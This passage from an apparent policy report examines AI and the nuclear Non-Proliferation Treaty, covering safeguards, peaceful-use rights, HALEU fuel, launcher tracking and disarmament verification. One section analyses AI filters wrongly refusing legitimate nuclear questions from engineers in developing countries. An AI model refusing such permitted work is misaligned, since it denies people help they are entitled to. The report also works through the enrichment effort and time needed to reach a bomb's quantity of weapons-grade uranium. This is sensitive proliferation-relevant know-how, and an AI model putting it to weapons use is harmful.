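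That would be hard to sustain once a tool had flagged a particular country. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an opinion article, warns that safeguards could face a crisis of political legitimacy if an AI system detected something and nobody could explain how. The IAEA has already had a milder version of this dispute without AI. When it proposed to plan inspections around each state as a whole, Russia and other members worried that subjective judgements and foreign intelligence would determine which states came under scrutiny. The agency had to hold consultations and publish a long clarification, *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014).

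Iran is a harder case. The Board found it in non-compliance the day before the first Israeli strikes, and Tehran called the IAEA report behind the finding politically motivated, according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. A later essay, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026), describes Iran's response as a political attack on the agency. The evidence in dispute was highly technical and concerned uranium particles, gaps in the accounts and missing explanations. Solid evidence did not keep politics out, but it gave other governments a basis for judging the accusation.

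ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025), a strongly partisan article, accused the IAEA of using predictive software from the American company Palantir against Iran. In October 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea that his inspectors blindly follow "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of his press conference. He said that AI helps to sort information, but people carry out the inspections and draw the conclusions. His denial was credible because the agency had physical evidence, and it would have been much less convincing if an AI alert had been the main reason for suspicion.

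Alvira's argument therefore works best for cameras at declared facilities, where the state knows what the software is meant to detect and both sides can watch the clip it flags. It works much less well for searching a whole country for undeclared sites, where even a request to visit implies suspicion and a detector as good as the one in the example would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real site it found.

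## What does AI change about the right to peaceful nuclear energy?

Developing countries can now ask for AI as a form of nuclear help under Article IV, but the companies that own the best models have no obligation to them under the treaty. AI also uses so much electricity that technology companies have started paying for reactors. The fuel for these extra reactors matters more for proliferation than the reactors themselves, because several of the new designs need uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

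### What Article IV promises

Under Article IV, every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", within the limits set by Articles I and II. Parties must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must also help develop nuclear energy elsewhere, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

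Article IV's duty to facilitate an exchange is weaker than a duty to supply. A government can meet this weaker duty by training foreign students, paying for IAEA projects or granting export licences promptly. Article IV does not entitle any country to a particular reactor or AI model.

Software that predicts how a reactor core will behave easily fits Article IV's phrase "scientific and technological information", whether engineers wrote its equations by hand or trained it on earlier results. A general chatbot fits less well because it was not built for nuclear energy, but its explanation of how to size a cooling pump is still technological information. Governments would find it hard to deny this while treating a chatbot's advice on warheads as assistance under Article I, because both articles use general words from 1968 and are subject to the same rules of interpretation.

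The larger obstacle is that Article IV binds only states. If a company in California refuses to answer a Kenyan engineer, the United States has not restricted anything. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, came much closer to a breach because a government issued it. For a short time it shut out foreign reactor engineers along with everyone else. The United States could still have replied that the order restricted a general product for reasons unrelated to nuclear energy, and that the engineers could use other models.

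### When may a supplier refuse?

Governments were arguing about the denial of nuclear technology long before AI. On 4 May 2026 Indonesia addressed the Review Conference on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. The movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) asks the conference to "reject any restrictions" on exchanges that peaceful nuclear energy requires. It complains about export control groups that exclude developing countries, and warns that governments must not use safety and security as a pretext for denial. The statement does not mention AI, but an AI filter that refuses nuclear questions on security grounds resembles the kind of denial it describes.

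The movement objects when suppliers refuse countries that have joined the treaty and accepted the rules, but in the same statement it demands a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards.

The Vienna Group of Ten calls compliance with the treaty's non-proliferation and verification requirements one of the "preconditions for cooperation", and regards export controls as a way to make cooperation possible. It also wants exporters to require an Additional Protocol before they agree to new supplies. Much of the dispute is about whether safeguards, which Article III requires, are a condition of the right. The Vienna Group says states exercise the right in conformity with Articles I, II and III, while the treaty itself, which the Non-Aligned Movement quotes, names only Articles I and II.

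The suppliers have a strong case when a buyer has broken its safeguards agreement, because they can no longer be confident that its programme is peaceful. Their case is weaker against a country that has accepted full safeguards but not the voluntary protocol. Article IV does not mention the protocol, and Article III requires safeguards to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

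### When a filter refuses an engineer

Export officials consider who the buyer is, but an AI company's filter mostly screens the content of the question. It may therefore treat an engineer at Ghana's safeguarded research reactor the same as one at a secret plant.

Anthropic's nuclear filter raised no false alarms in its published test, but the test included only about 80 harmless prompts. Suppose 500 engineers in a country planning its first power reactor each ask a model 20 nuclear questions a month, and the company refuses every question the filter flags. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of their questions, 100 would be refused each month, compared with ten if it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent.

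If an AI model refuses a legitimate question, a French engineer can ask a colleague, but an engineer in a country with thirty reactor physicists may have to give up or use a weaker open-weight model. Wrongful refusals would probably cluster around enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel, where civil and military knowledge overlap most. A country that imports its reactors and fuel mostly needs help with siting, cooling, maintenance and regulation, and a reasonably accurate filter would not block questions about these. The refusals would be a bigger obstacle for a country that wants to make its own fuel, which suppliers are already reluctant to help.

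No AI company appears to have published how often its models refuse nuclear engineers, either overall or by country. Companies could reduce the problem by checking users' identities and loosening the filter for staff at safeguarded facilities. They would then have to decide whose credentials to trust. If they accepted credentials from American and European universities more readily than those from African ones, they would create the discrimination that the Non-Aligned Movement objects to.

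### How much nuclear power will data centres use?

The best-known forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich energy-consuming countries that has no connection with the IAEA. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. In November 2026 the IEA put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

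By comparison, the world's reactors generated 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026). A large, one-gigawatt (GW) reactor running 90 per cent of the time generates about 7.9 TWh a year. Meeting the whole increase of about 515 TWh with nuclear power would take about 65 new reactors of that size by 2030.

Nobody could build that many reactors in time, because a data centre takes a year or two to build and a reactor usually takes several times as long. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 per cent of American data centres' electricity in 2030, and coal nearly half of the power for AI data centres in China. Nuclear power's share should grow later. According to *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary by the Spanish nuclear industry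 association Foro Nuclear, reactors supply an additional 190 TWh to data centres by 2035 in the IEA's 2025 outlook. That is the output of about 24 large reactors.

Most of the current nuclear revival has causes other than AI. Nearly 90 GW of capacity was under construction in mid-2026, the most for over 35 years, and more than 50 countries had plans or targets for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). The IEA attributes the revival mainly to the energy crisis that followed the war in the Middle East, and names AI as one of several newer sources of demand. AI will therefore account for only part of the extra nuclear material that inspectors have to track.

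### Which reactors have AI companies paid for?

Technology companies have signed many nuclear contracts, but the plants are at very different stages.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Talen | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania; up to 1,920 megawatts (MW) | Operating since the 1980s |
| Meta and Constellation | Clinton, Illinois; about 1,100 MW | Operating since 1987; contract starts in 2027 |
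| Microsoft and Constellation | Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1; 835 MW | Closed in 2019; owner announced a restart for 2027 |
| Google and NextEra | Duane Arnold, Iowa; 615 MW | Closed in 2020; owner announced a restart for 2029 |
| Google and Kairos Power | Hermes 2, Tennessee; 50 MW | Construction permit since 2024; needs a separate operating licence |
| Amazon and X-energy | Several sites; more than 5,000 MW by 2039 | Announced in 2024 as a long-term target; each plant needs its own licences |

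Amazon and Meta are buying electricity from reactors that are already running, so their contracts add little to the world's nuclear material, though they may keep the plants open longer. The two restarted reactors would use ordinary fuel.

Kairos and X-energy are developing small modular reactors (SMRs), which typically produce up to 300 MW and would be built largely in sections in factories. The IEA's 2025 outlook counted agreements and expressions of interest for 30 GW of SMRs, mainly for data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA*. That would be 100 reactors of 300 MW each, but companies that express interest are not committed to buying. Longer-term forecasts are even less certain. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, describes a "high case" of 284 GW, or about 950 reactors of that size.

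All the plants in the table are in the United States, where the treaty does not require safeguards. Other members will be affected if technology companies' money makes these designs cheap enough to export. The Non-Aligned Movement warned in May that SMRs should not "redefine" developing countries' access to nuclear energy. One plausible fear is that suppliers will offer small reactors with imported fuel and treat a request for anything beyond that as suspicious.

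### Why the fuel matters

Ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and so do some SMRs. The designs from Kairos, X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which the industry calls high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU.

Small cores need richer fuel because neutrons escape from them more easily, so a larger share of the uranium must be uranium-235 to keep the chain reaction going. Reactors that rely on fast neutrons, such as TerraPower's, need richer fuel at any size, because a fast neutron is much less likely than a slow one to split a uranium-235 nucleus. Richer fuel can also last longer.

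Enrichment companies measure their effort in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies the formula to 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. This amount is one significant quantity, the IAEA's benchmark for a single bomb. The table assumes a small plant that performs 5,000 units of work a year and leaves 0.25 per cent uranium-235 in the waste when it starts from natural uranium, or 0.71 per cent when it starts from fuel.

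| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time at the small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.71 per cent | 5,400 kg | 5,800 units | 14 months |
| Ordinary fuel, 5 per cent | 580 kg | 1,200 units | 3 months |
| HALEU, 19.75 per cent | 130 kg | 440 units | 1 month |

Starting from HALEU saves more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work. Even starting from ordinary fuel saves about four-fifths, so the Briefing Book's halfway point of 13.5 per cent is much too high by this measure. A real programme would take longer than the table suggests, because it would first have to turn the fuel back into a gas and might have to rearrange its centrifuges.

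IAEA practice reflects only part of this difference. The agency classes all uranium enriched to below 20 per cent as low-enriched, so its one-year detection goal also applies to HALEU. It sets the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium at 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 380 kg of HALEU. The country with a secret plant in the example would need a third of that amount and one month.

The US Department of Energy has projected that American developers could need more than 40 tonnes of HALEU by 2030, enough for about 300 bombs if enriched further. In 2024 five scientists, including Richard Garwin, who worked on the first hydrogen bomb, argued in the journal *Science* that about a tonne of HALEU could make a crude bomb without further enrichment. They proposed limiting enrichment to 10 to 12 per cent. Their view is disputed, since governments have long treated uranium enriched to below 20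 per cent as impractical for weapons.

American plants making this fuel for American reactors add little to the risk of proliferation. The risk is greater if other countries build their own enrichment plants. A one-gigawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and producing that much uranium enriched to 5 per cent takes about 160,000 units of work. The same amount of work would produce enough weapons-grade uranium for 27 bombs. A plant built to fuel just one large reactor would therefore have far more capacity than a small bomb programme needs, although a country would have to expel or deceive inspectors to use it that way.

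Many countries insist on the right to build such plants. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claims a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), and the Non-Aligned Movement takes the same position. Most countries with a few reactors have little commercial reason to make their own fuel, because buying it abroad is cheaper. This is less true of HALEU, which has very few suppliers. When American companies designed their HALEU reactors, Russia was the only commercial seller, and the main American producer, Centrus, had made only about 900 kg by mid-2025. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supplier, but it is enriched to just under 5 per cent, which is too low for HALEU reactors. A country that bought a HALEU reactor would therefore have a better commercial reason than most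 to enrich its own uranium.

### AI inside the plants

AI can also help operators run their existing reactors. South Korea's KHNP, France's EDF and two American national laboratories already use it to support reactor design, diagnose mechanical faults and handle regulatory information, according to Schiff and Ashtakala. For example, software can learn a pump's normal vibration and warn engineers when the vibration changes, so they can replace a worn bearing at the next planned shutdown.

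KHNP, the Russian state company Rosatom and Purdue University are also working on digital twins, which are computer models of a reactor updated with live measurements. Staff can rehearse a fault on the twin without affecting the plant. Schiff and Ashtakala include remote control among its uses. That would be a much bigger step, because a twin that controls the reactor needs a two-way connection, while one that only monitors it can receive data through a one-way link that gives a hacker no route back to the plant.

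Before its discovery in 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. A digital twin that took its data from sensors compromised in this way would also show normal operation, and engineers would miss the problem unless they compared the twin with instruments the attacker could not reach.

Developers have also started using AI for paperwork. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced software to draft the engineering and safety reports that companies submit for nuclear permits, with people checking the drafts. These reports run to many hundreds of pages and reuse a lot of earlier material, so a language model could save a great deal of time. But it could also insert a wrong figure into a fluent paragraph, and a regulator using a similar model to review the report might miss the error.

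An article in Global Security Review argues that AI could improve construction schedules and supply chains enough to make small reactors more "bankable", but it gives no figures. It also calls "black box" systems incompatible with a strong safety culture. That objection is fair for a system that could move control rods, but too broad for a pump monitor, as long as engineers keep up their ordinary inspections and a false warning leads only to an extra inspection.

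The IAEA's work on AI for plant safety and security was still exploratory in January 2026, according to Schiff and Ashtakala. They propose that the United States, Britain, France and the Vienna Group of Ten work with the agency to create an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center". The center would offer training, joint research and regulatory support to power plant operators in developing countries. It would do so under the Peaceful Uses Initiative, through which governments contribute voluntarily to IAEA projects.

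This would meet part of the Non-Aligned Movement's demand for a better-trained workforce. But the movement also wants "sustainable and predictable financing" for technical cooperation, which voluntary contributions cannot guarantee. The proposed coalition leaves out Russia, the leading exporter of reactors, and China, so the centre might know little about the plants of those two countries' customers. The centre might be more useful if it also gave engineers supervised access to AI models. If a commercial filter blocked an engineer's legitimate question, the engineer could then put it to a model in Vienna and have a specialist check the answer.

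## Does AI make nuclear disarmament harder or easier?

AI has probably made nuclear disarmament slightly harder so far. Governments fear that it will help their enemies find hidden missiles and submarines, so they want more weapons or better-hidden ones. AI can also help verify that a country has cut its arsenal, but in mid-2026 the nuclear-weapon States were not negotiating any cuts, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

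### Must the parties succeed, or only try?

Article VI requires the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but it does not make clear whether they must reach an agreement or only make a serious attempt.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, but they also addressed disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. They held that Article VI goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and requires "a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects (International Court of Justice, 1996). According to the UN's summary of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges agreed unanimously that states must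 pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" the negotiations they start.

A doctor has an obligation of conduct, which means she must treat a patient with care but has not breached her duty if the patient dies. Under an obligation of result, a party that fails has to explain why. The court's reading is stronger than the treaty's wording, which only requires states to "pursue" negotiations, and advisory opinions do not bind states. No state can conclude a negotiation alone, so on both readings it would be hard to condemn a government that negotiated seriously and failed because the others refused.

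The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sought a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice. In April 2014 it filed separate applications against nine nuclear-armed states, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. Of those three, only Britain belongs to the NPT.

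The International Court of Justice dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against Britain in October 2016 by eight votes to eight, with the president's casting vote. *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the court's judgment, explains that the court can only hear a dispute, and that a dispute exists only if the accused state knew, or must have known, that the other side opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal duties, but Britain did not attend, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The judges therefore did not consider whether Britain had complied with Article VI.

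A government that wanted to challenge the use of AI in British nuclear forces at the International Court of Justice would first have to tell Britain exactly which conduct it considered unlawful. In 2017, Britain also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear-weapon States also consent and take part. A binding judgment on AI and Article VI is therefore very unlikely.

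### Do the promises of 2000 and 2010 bind?

Two Review Conferences agreed on more specific commitments. The *2000 NPT RevCon Final Document* (NPT Review Conference, 2000) lists 13 practical steps, including a ban on nuclear tests, talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, lower alert levels, and better ways to verify disarmament. The nuclear-weapon States also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The NPT Review Conference (2010) reaffirmed these steps and added a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament.

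The parties have carried out little of this. The Clinton administration supported the 13 steps, but the Bush administration later repudiated them (Disarming Conflict, *The NPT Review Conference IV*, 2010). One step called for strengthening the treaty that limited missile defences, but the United States left that treaty in 2002. In *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report*, Acheson (2015) found definite progress on five of the 22 disarmament actions, compared with 12 of 23 on non-proliferation and 11 of 18 on nuclear energy. Her organisation campaigns for disarmament and may assess progress strictly, but that alone would not explain such a large difference between the pillars.

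Williams notes that states disagree about whether these commitments are legally binding. Supporters of the binding view can argue that all the parties at the conference agreed on how to carry out the treaty, and that interpreters must take such agreements into account. Opponents can point out that the documents are not treaties, that no parliament ratified them, and that some steps refer to agreements that no longer exist. It is easier to defend the view that the documents created no new treaty obligations but are good evidence of what the parties thought good faith required, and that a state that ignores nearly all the commitments should have to explain why.

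The passage most relevant to AI is in the 2010 document, which recognises the "legitimate interests" of non-nuclear-weapon States in seeing the nuclear-weapon States constrain "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017), by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, says that an earlier draft spoke of "ceasing the development" and that the nuclear-weapon States had it weakened. Inter Press Service's *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) also reported that the nuclear powers removed anything that required meaningful short-term steps.

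The surviving passage recognises an interest but imposes no duty. If it did, software that helped a nuclear missile find its target would clearly count as a qualitative improvement, and software that scheduled submarine repairs would not. Early-warning software is harder to classify because it is not part of a weapon but can make a whole arsenal quicker to use.

### Could AI in nuclear forces breach Article VI?

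Putting AI into nuclear forces would probably not breach Article VI by itself. The article requires negotiation and does not expressly forbid states from modernising their weapons in the meantime. Some uses of AI could reduce the danger of accidental war, which is one of the aims in the treaty's preamble.

The argument for a breach would have to rest on good faith. In remarks published by PNND, a network of parliamentarians for disarmament, one speaker describes good faith as keeping agreements "in a manner true to their purposes" and working sincerely towards their goals. If a state refused all talks while racing to deploy AI that could find its rivals' missiles, it would be making the agreed goal harder to reach, and its AI programme would be evidence of bad faith. Its refusal to negotiate would still be the main violation.

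The five nuclear-weapon States may already be violating Article VI, even without AI. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with the article. He cites the absence of negotiations and the risk of a global build-up, and does not mention AI. Cesar Jaramillo argues in Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026) that without clear measures of progress, "good faith cannot be distinguished from repetition". The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon States, holds that managing technologies such as AI does not directly implement Article VI. On that view, the five could not satisfy the article by promising to use AI responsibly.

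So AI does more to make Article VI harder to fulfil than to create new violations of it. It does this mostly by changing what governments think they need.

### How better tracking leads to more weapons

Nuclear-armed states put some of their weapons on submarines or trucks that can leave their bases and hide, so that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. AI could help an enemy find these submarines and trucks by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and sonar, and by predicting where they will go next.

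A government that fears this can hide its launchers better. It can also build more, which adds to the arms race that Article VI is meant to end. Or it can plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. That goes against the commitments of 2000 and 2010, which called for nuclear forces to be less ready to fire.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected evidence of this fear for SIPRI in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. A 2024 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threatened American missile submarines. It recommended adding missiles on trucks, although researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had written in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly worried about American technology for tracking such missiles.

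These documents are good evidence of what experts fear, but they don't show that anyone can do what they describe. Su and colleagues also attribute the modernisation of nuclear arsenals "in large part" to emerging technologies such as AI. That seems too strong, since states also modernise because old missiles wear out and because their rivals are building more. China's new missile silos, for example, are easy to find from space, but their number offers protection because an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each.

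### Why small improvements in tracking matter so much

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and wants 50 to survive an attack. The number that survive is:

survivors = launchers × (1 − share the enemy finds and destroys)

| Share found and destroyed | Survivors out of 200 | Launchers needed for 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 |
| 75 per cent | 50 | 200 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 500 |
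| 95 per cent | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 per cent | 2 | 5,000 |

If the enemy can destroy half the launchers, the country could safely give up 100 of its 200. If the enemy can destroy 95 per cent, the country needs five times as many as it has. The number needed doubles as the share the enemy can destroy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, then grows fivefold between 95 and 99 per cent, so small improvements in tracking have the largest effect when tracking is already very good.

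For an attacker, a 95 per cent success rate would still leave ten of the 200 launchers to fire back, and each might destroy a city. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one, assuming the outcomes were independent. Tracking could frighten a country into a large build-up long before the tracking was good enough to make an attack safe. Exaggerated claims about AI can therefore damage disarmament even if the technology works poorly.

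The country could instead hide its launchers better. If that cut the enemy's success rate from 95 to 75 per cent, the country would have its 50 surviving launchers without building more. Whether AI leads to more weapons depends partly on whether hiding launchers stays cheaper than building them.

### What can tracking do now?

No government publishes how many of its rivals' launchers it could find. An attacker has to detect a launcher, keep track of it and hit it. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys 73 per cent of the launchers, and about 54 out of 200 survive. To destroy 95 per cent, each step would have to work more than 98 per cent of the time.

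Satellites are already good at the first step when the target is parked or fixed. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) includes commercial images of a base in Pakistan where analysts can recognise mobile launchers by their size and number of axles. In 2021, several teams of private analysts found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months. Algorithms can also count and classify bombers at an air base.

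Moving targets are much harder to hit. A truck driving at 50 km an hour can go 25 km in half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If one warhead can destroy any truck within 5 km, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover the whole circle the truck might have reached. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, and AI could predict the likeliest ones, so the attacker would need fewer. But the attacker would need fresh information until the warhead arrived, not just a single satellite picture.

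In the best-known wartime attempt to find and destroy mobile missiles, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scuds in 1991. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey later found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher, partly because Iraq used decoys and hid its launchers quickly. The campaign shows how hard the task is, but it is weaker evidence of what is possible in 2026, because drones, radar satellites and image-recognition software have improved greatly since then.

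Ukraine's war with Russia offers newer evidence, though none of it involves hidden nuclear missiles. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones launched from lorries inside Russia destroyed about ten military aircraft, by American estimates, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones switched to AI guidance when they lost their signal. The aircraft were parked in the open at known bases, so they were far easier to find than a missile truck in a forest.

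The same war shows that countermeasures work. Wooden decoys of Ukraine's American-made rocket launchers drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles, the Washington Post reported in 2022. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of the American Excalibur artillery shell from about 70 to 6 per cent. Ballistic missiles don't depend on satellite navigation as those shells do, but the drones that would have to follow a mobile launcher often do, and they also need a data link.

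Decoys work best when the attacker is short of weapons. Suppose the country with 200 launchers adds 200 convincing decoys, and the attacker can hit only 190 targets. On average, the attacker would destroy 95 real launchers, leaving 105. AI might learn to tell the decoys from real launchers, but the defender can also use AI to improve the decoys or schedule launcher movements between satellite passes.

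There is no public evidence that any navy can routinely follow another country's missile submarines across the open ocean. A 2020 study from the Australian National University judged it likely that the oceans would become "transparent" by the 2050s, but that forecast depends on sensors that do not yet exist in the numbers required. Britain and France would have the most to lose if submarines could be tracked this way, because each may have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time and neither could afford to build many more.

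The public evidence gives more reason to worry about bombers at known bases than about launchers or submarines on the move. A cautious government may still plan for the worst, since it cannot see its rivals' secret programmes and a new submarine takes more than a decade to build.

### Counting weapons after New START

AI could make disarmament easier if it made cuts easier to check. Until it expired in 2026, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia set the standard. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

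New START expired on 5 February 2026. Guterres (2026) said in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* that the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in over half a century. President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, and China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage".

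Putin's offer did not depend on inspectors or new technology, so better verification would not have saved it. But Russia's opposition to inspections would be an obstacle to any replacement, and satellites could help overcome it.

Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which both countries make their weapons visible from space. One side would choose a silo or a docked submarine, and the other would open its doors or hatches while a satellite passed overhead. Mobile launchers and bombers could carry unique markings. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would monitor bases continuously, and AI would count the aircraft and flag changes between passes.

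SALT II is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union observed its limits until 1986, although the treaty never entered into force, and relied largely on satellites and other intelligence to monitor compliance. In January 2025, nearly five years after the last New START inspection, the State Department said with "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out large-scale activity above that treaty's limits. The department was much less sure about warheads, and could not determine that Russia had stayed below 1,550 throughout the year.

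Warheads are harder to count because several can be hidden under one missile's nose cone. Morić and Korda suggest either assuming a fixed number for each missile or uncovering the warheads for a satellite to photograph. A photograph could set an upper limit on the number of warheads but could not show which were real and which were dummies. In one commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, which showed details as small as 30 cm, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective water seals. American military satellites can capture details of 10 cm or smaller, but governments are reluctant to publish such images.

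Satellites are also of little use for monitoring warheads in storage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that American treaties with Moscow mainly limited weapons that were ready to use. The Federation of American Scientists points out that covering every warhead would add many more sites, and inspecting them all might be too expensive and disruptive. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) discuss how to verify disarmament from outside a site, using satellite images, air and soil sampling over wide areas, and sensors around the perimeter. The tasks they list include finding secret weapons stores. AI would have the same trouble with rare targets and false alarms in this search as it does in looking for secret enrichment plants.

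Hidden weapons matter more as arsenals shrink. If two countries are allowed 700 launchers each, one that hides seven extra has 1 per cent more than the other. If they have cut to ten each, the same seven would give it 70 per cent more. AI and satellites are therefore good enough to verify a freeze or modest cuts, but not the total elimination that the court said Article VI requires.

Verification can also weaken a country's security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that research on AI and satellites in arms control has focused on the benefits of transparency and paid little attention to the security risks. Daily satellite photographs of a marked launcher would make it easy to count, but an enemy could also use them to train AI to recognize its movement patterns. Decoys protect launchers from attack but make an accurate count harder. A country can accept a treaty that relies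 on such monitoring if it feels safe enough to be photographed, but better tracking makes countries feel less safe.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

To confirm that a country has dismantled a warhead, inspectors first need to know that the object is a warhead. They could identify it by its radiation, but detailed measurements would also reveal its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurements, keeps them hidden and shows only a green or red light.

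In August 2000, at Los Alamos, the United States showed Russian officials a device that checked a plutonium component from an American weapon. It measured properties such as the type and mass of the plutonium but displayed only whether the component had passed. In 2009, Britain and Norway practised the wider process of verifying dismantlement. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. The NPT's parties praised the cooperation in their 2010 document. The exercise tested how inspectors could follow an object through dismantlement, but because it used cobalt, it could not test whether they would recognise a real warhead.

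A newer method compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through the object and leave a pattern on detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the expected pattern:

- At one point the genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, so the host loads 700 there. The total is 1,000.
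- At another it lets 450 through, so the host loads 550. The total is again 1,000.
- If a fake lets 600 through at the second point, the total there is 1,150, and the inspector sees a mismatch.

If the object matches, every detector shows 1,000, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A host could try to cheat by loading a different negative to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the accepted warhead and which behind the object under test. A host who cheats then has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each test, and a 97 per cent chance over five tests.

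Researchers at Princeton tried this method in 2016 and could tell apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In 2018 a team at MIT tested a different technique, based on how atomic nuclei absorb and re-emit gamma rays, on mock warheads containing depleted uranium. It detected fakes in which lead replaced the uranium. Both results are encouraging, but neither team used a real warhead, and no treaty has relied on either method.

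AI has played little part in these trials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy had designed a system in which a neural network distinguishes real warheads from fakes and a perforated screen scrambles the design information. They trained the network on simulated components. AI might cope well with noisy measurements or slightly different types of warhead.

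A neural network would also make the sealed device harder to trust. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device to give a passing result, and the host worries that it records secrets. Both sides can check a simple circuit, but it is very hard to prove that a neural network has no hidden trigger, or that its weights have not stored part of a warhead's design. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead built a measuring device around a 1970s processor, the kind used in the Apple II. The processor is simple enough to examine closely, and its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

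### Why inspectors cannot check the software

A satellite can count missiles and a neutron test can compare warheads, but neither shows what software a weapon system runs. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program chooses its target. Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that engineers can change what a command system does by updating its software, without changing any visible hardware.

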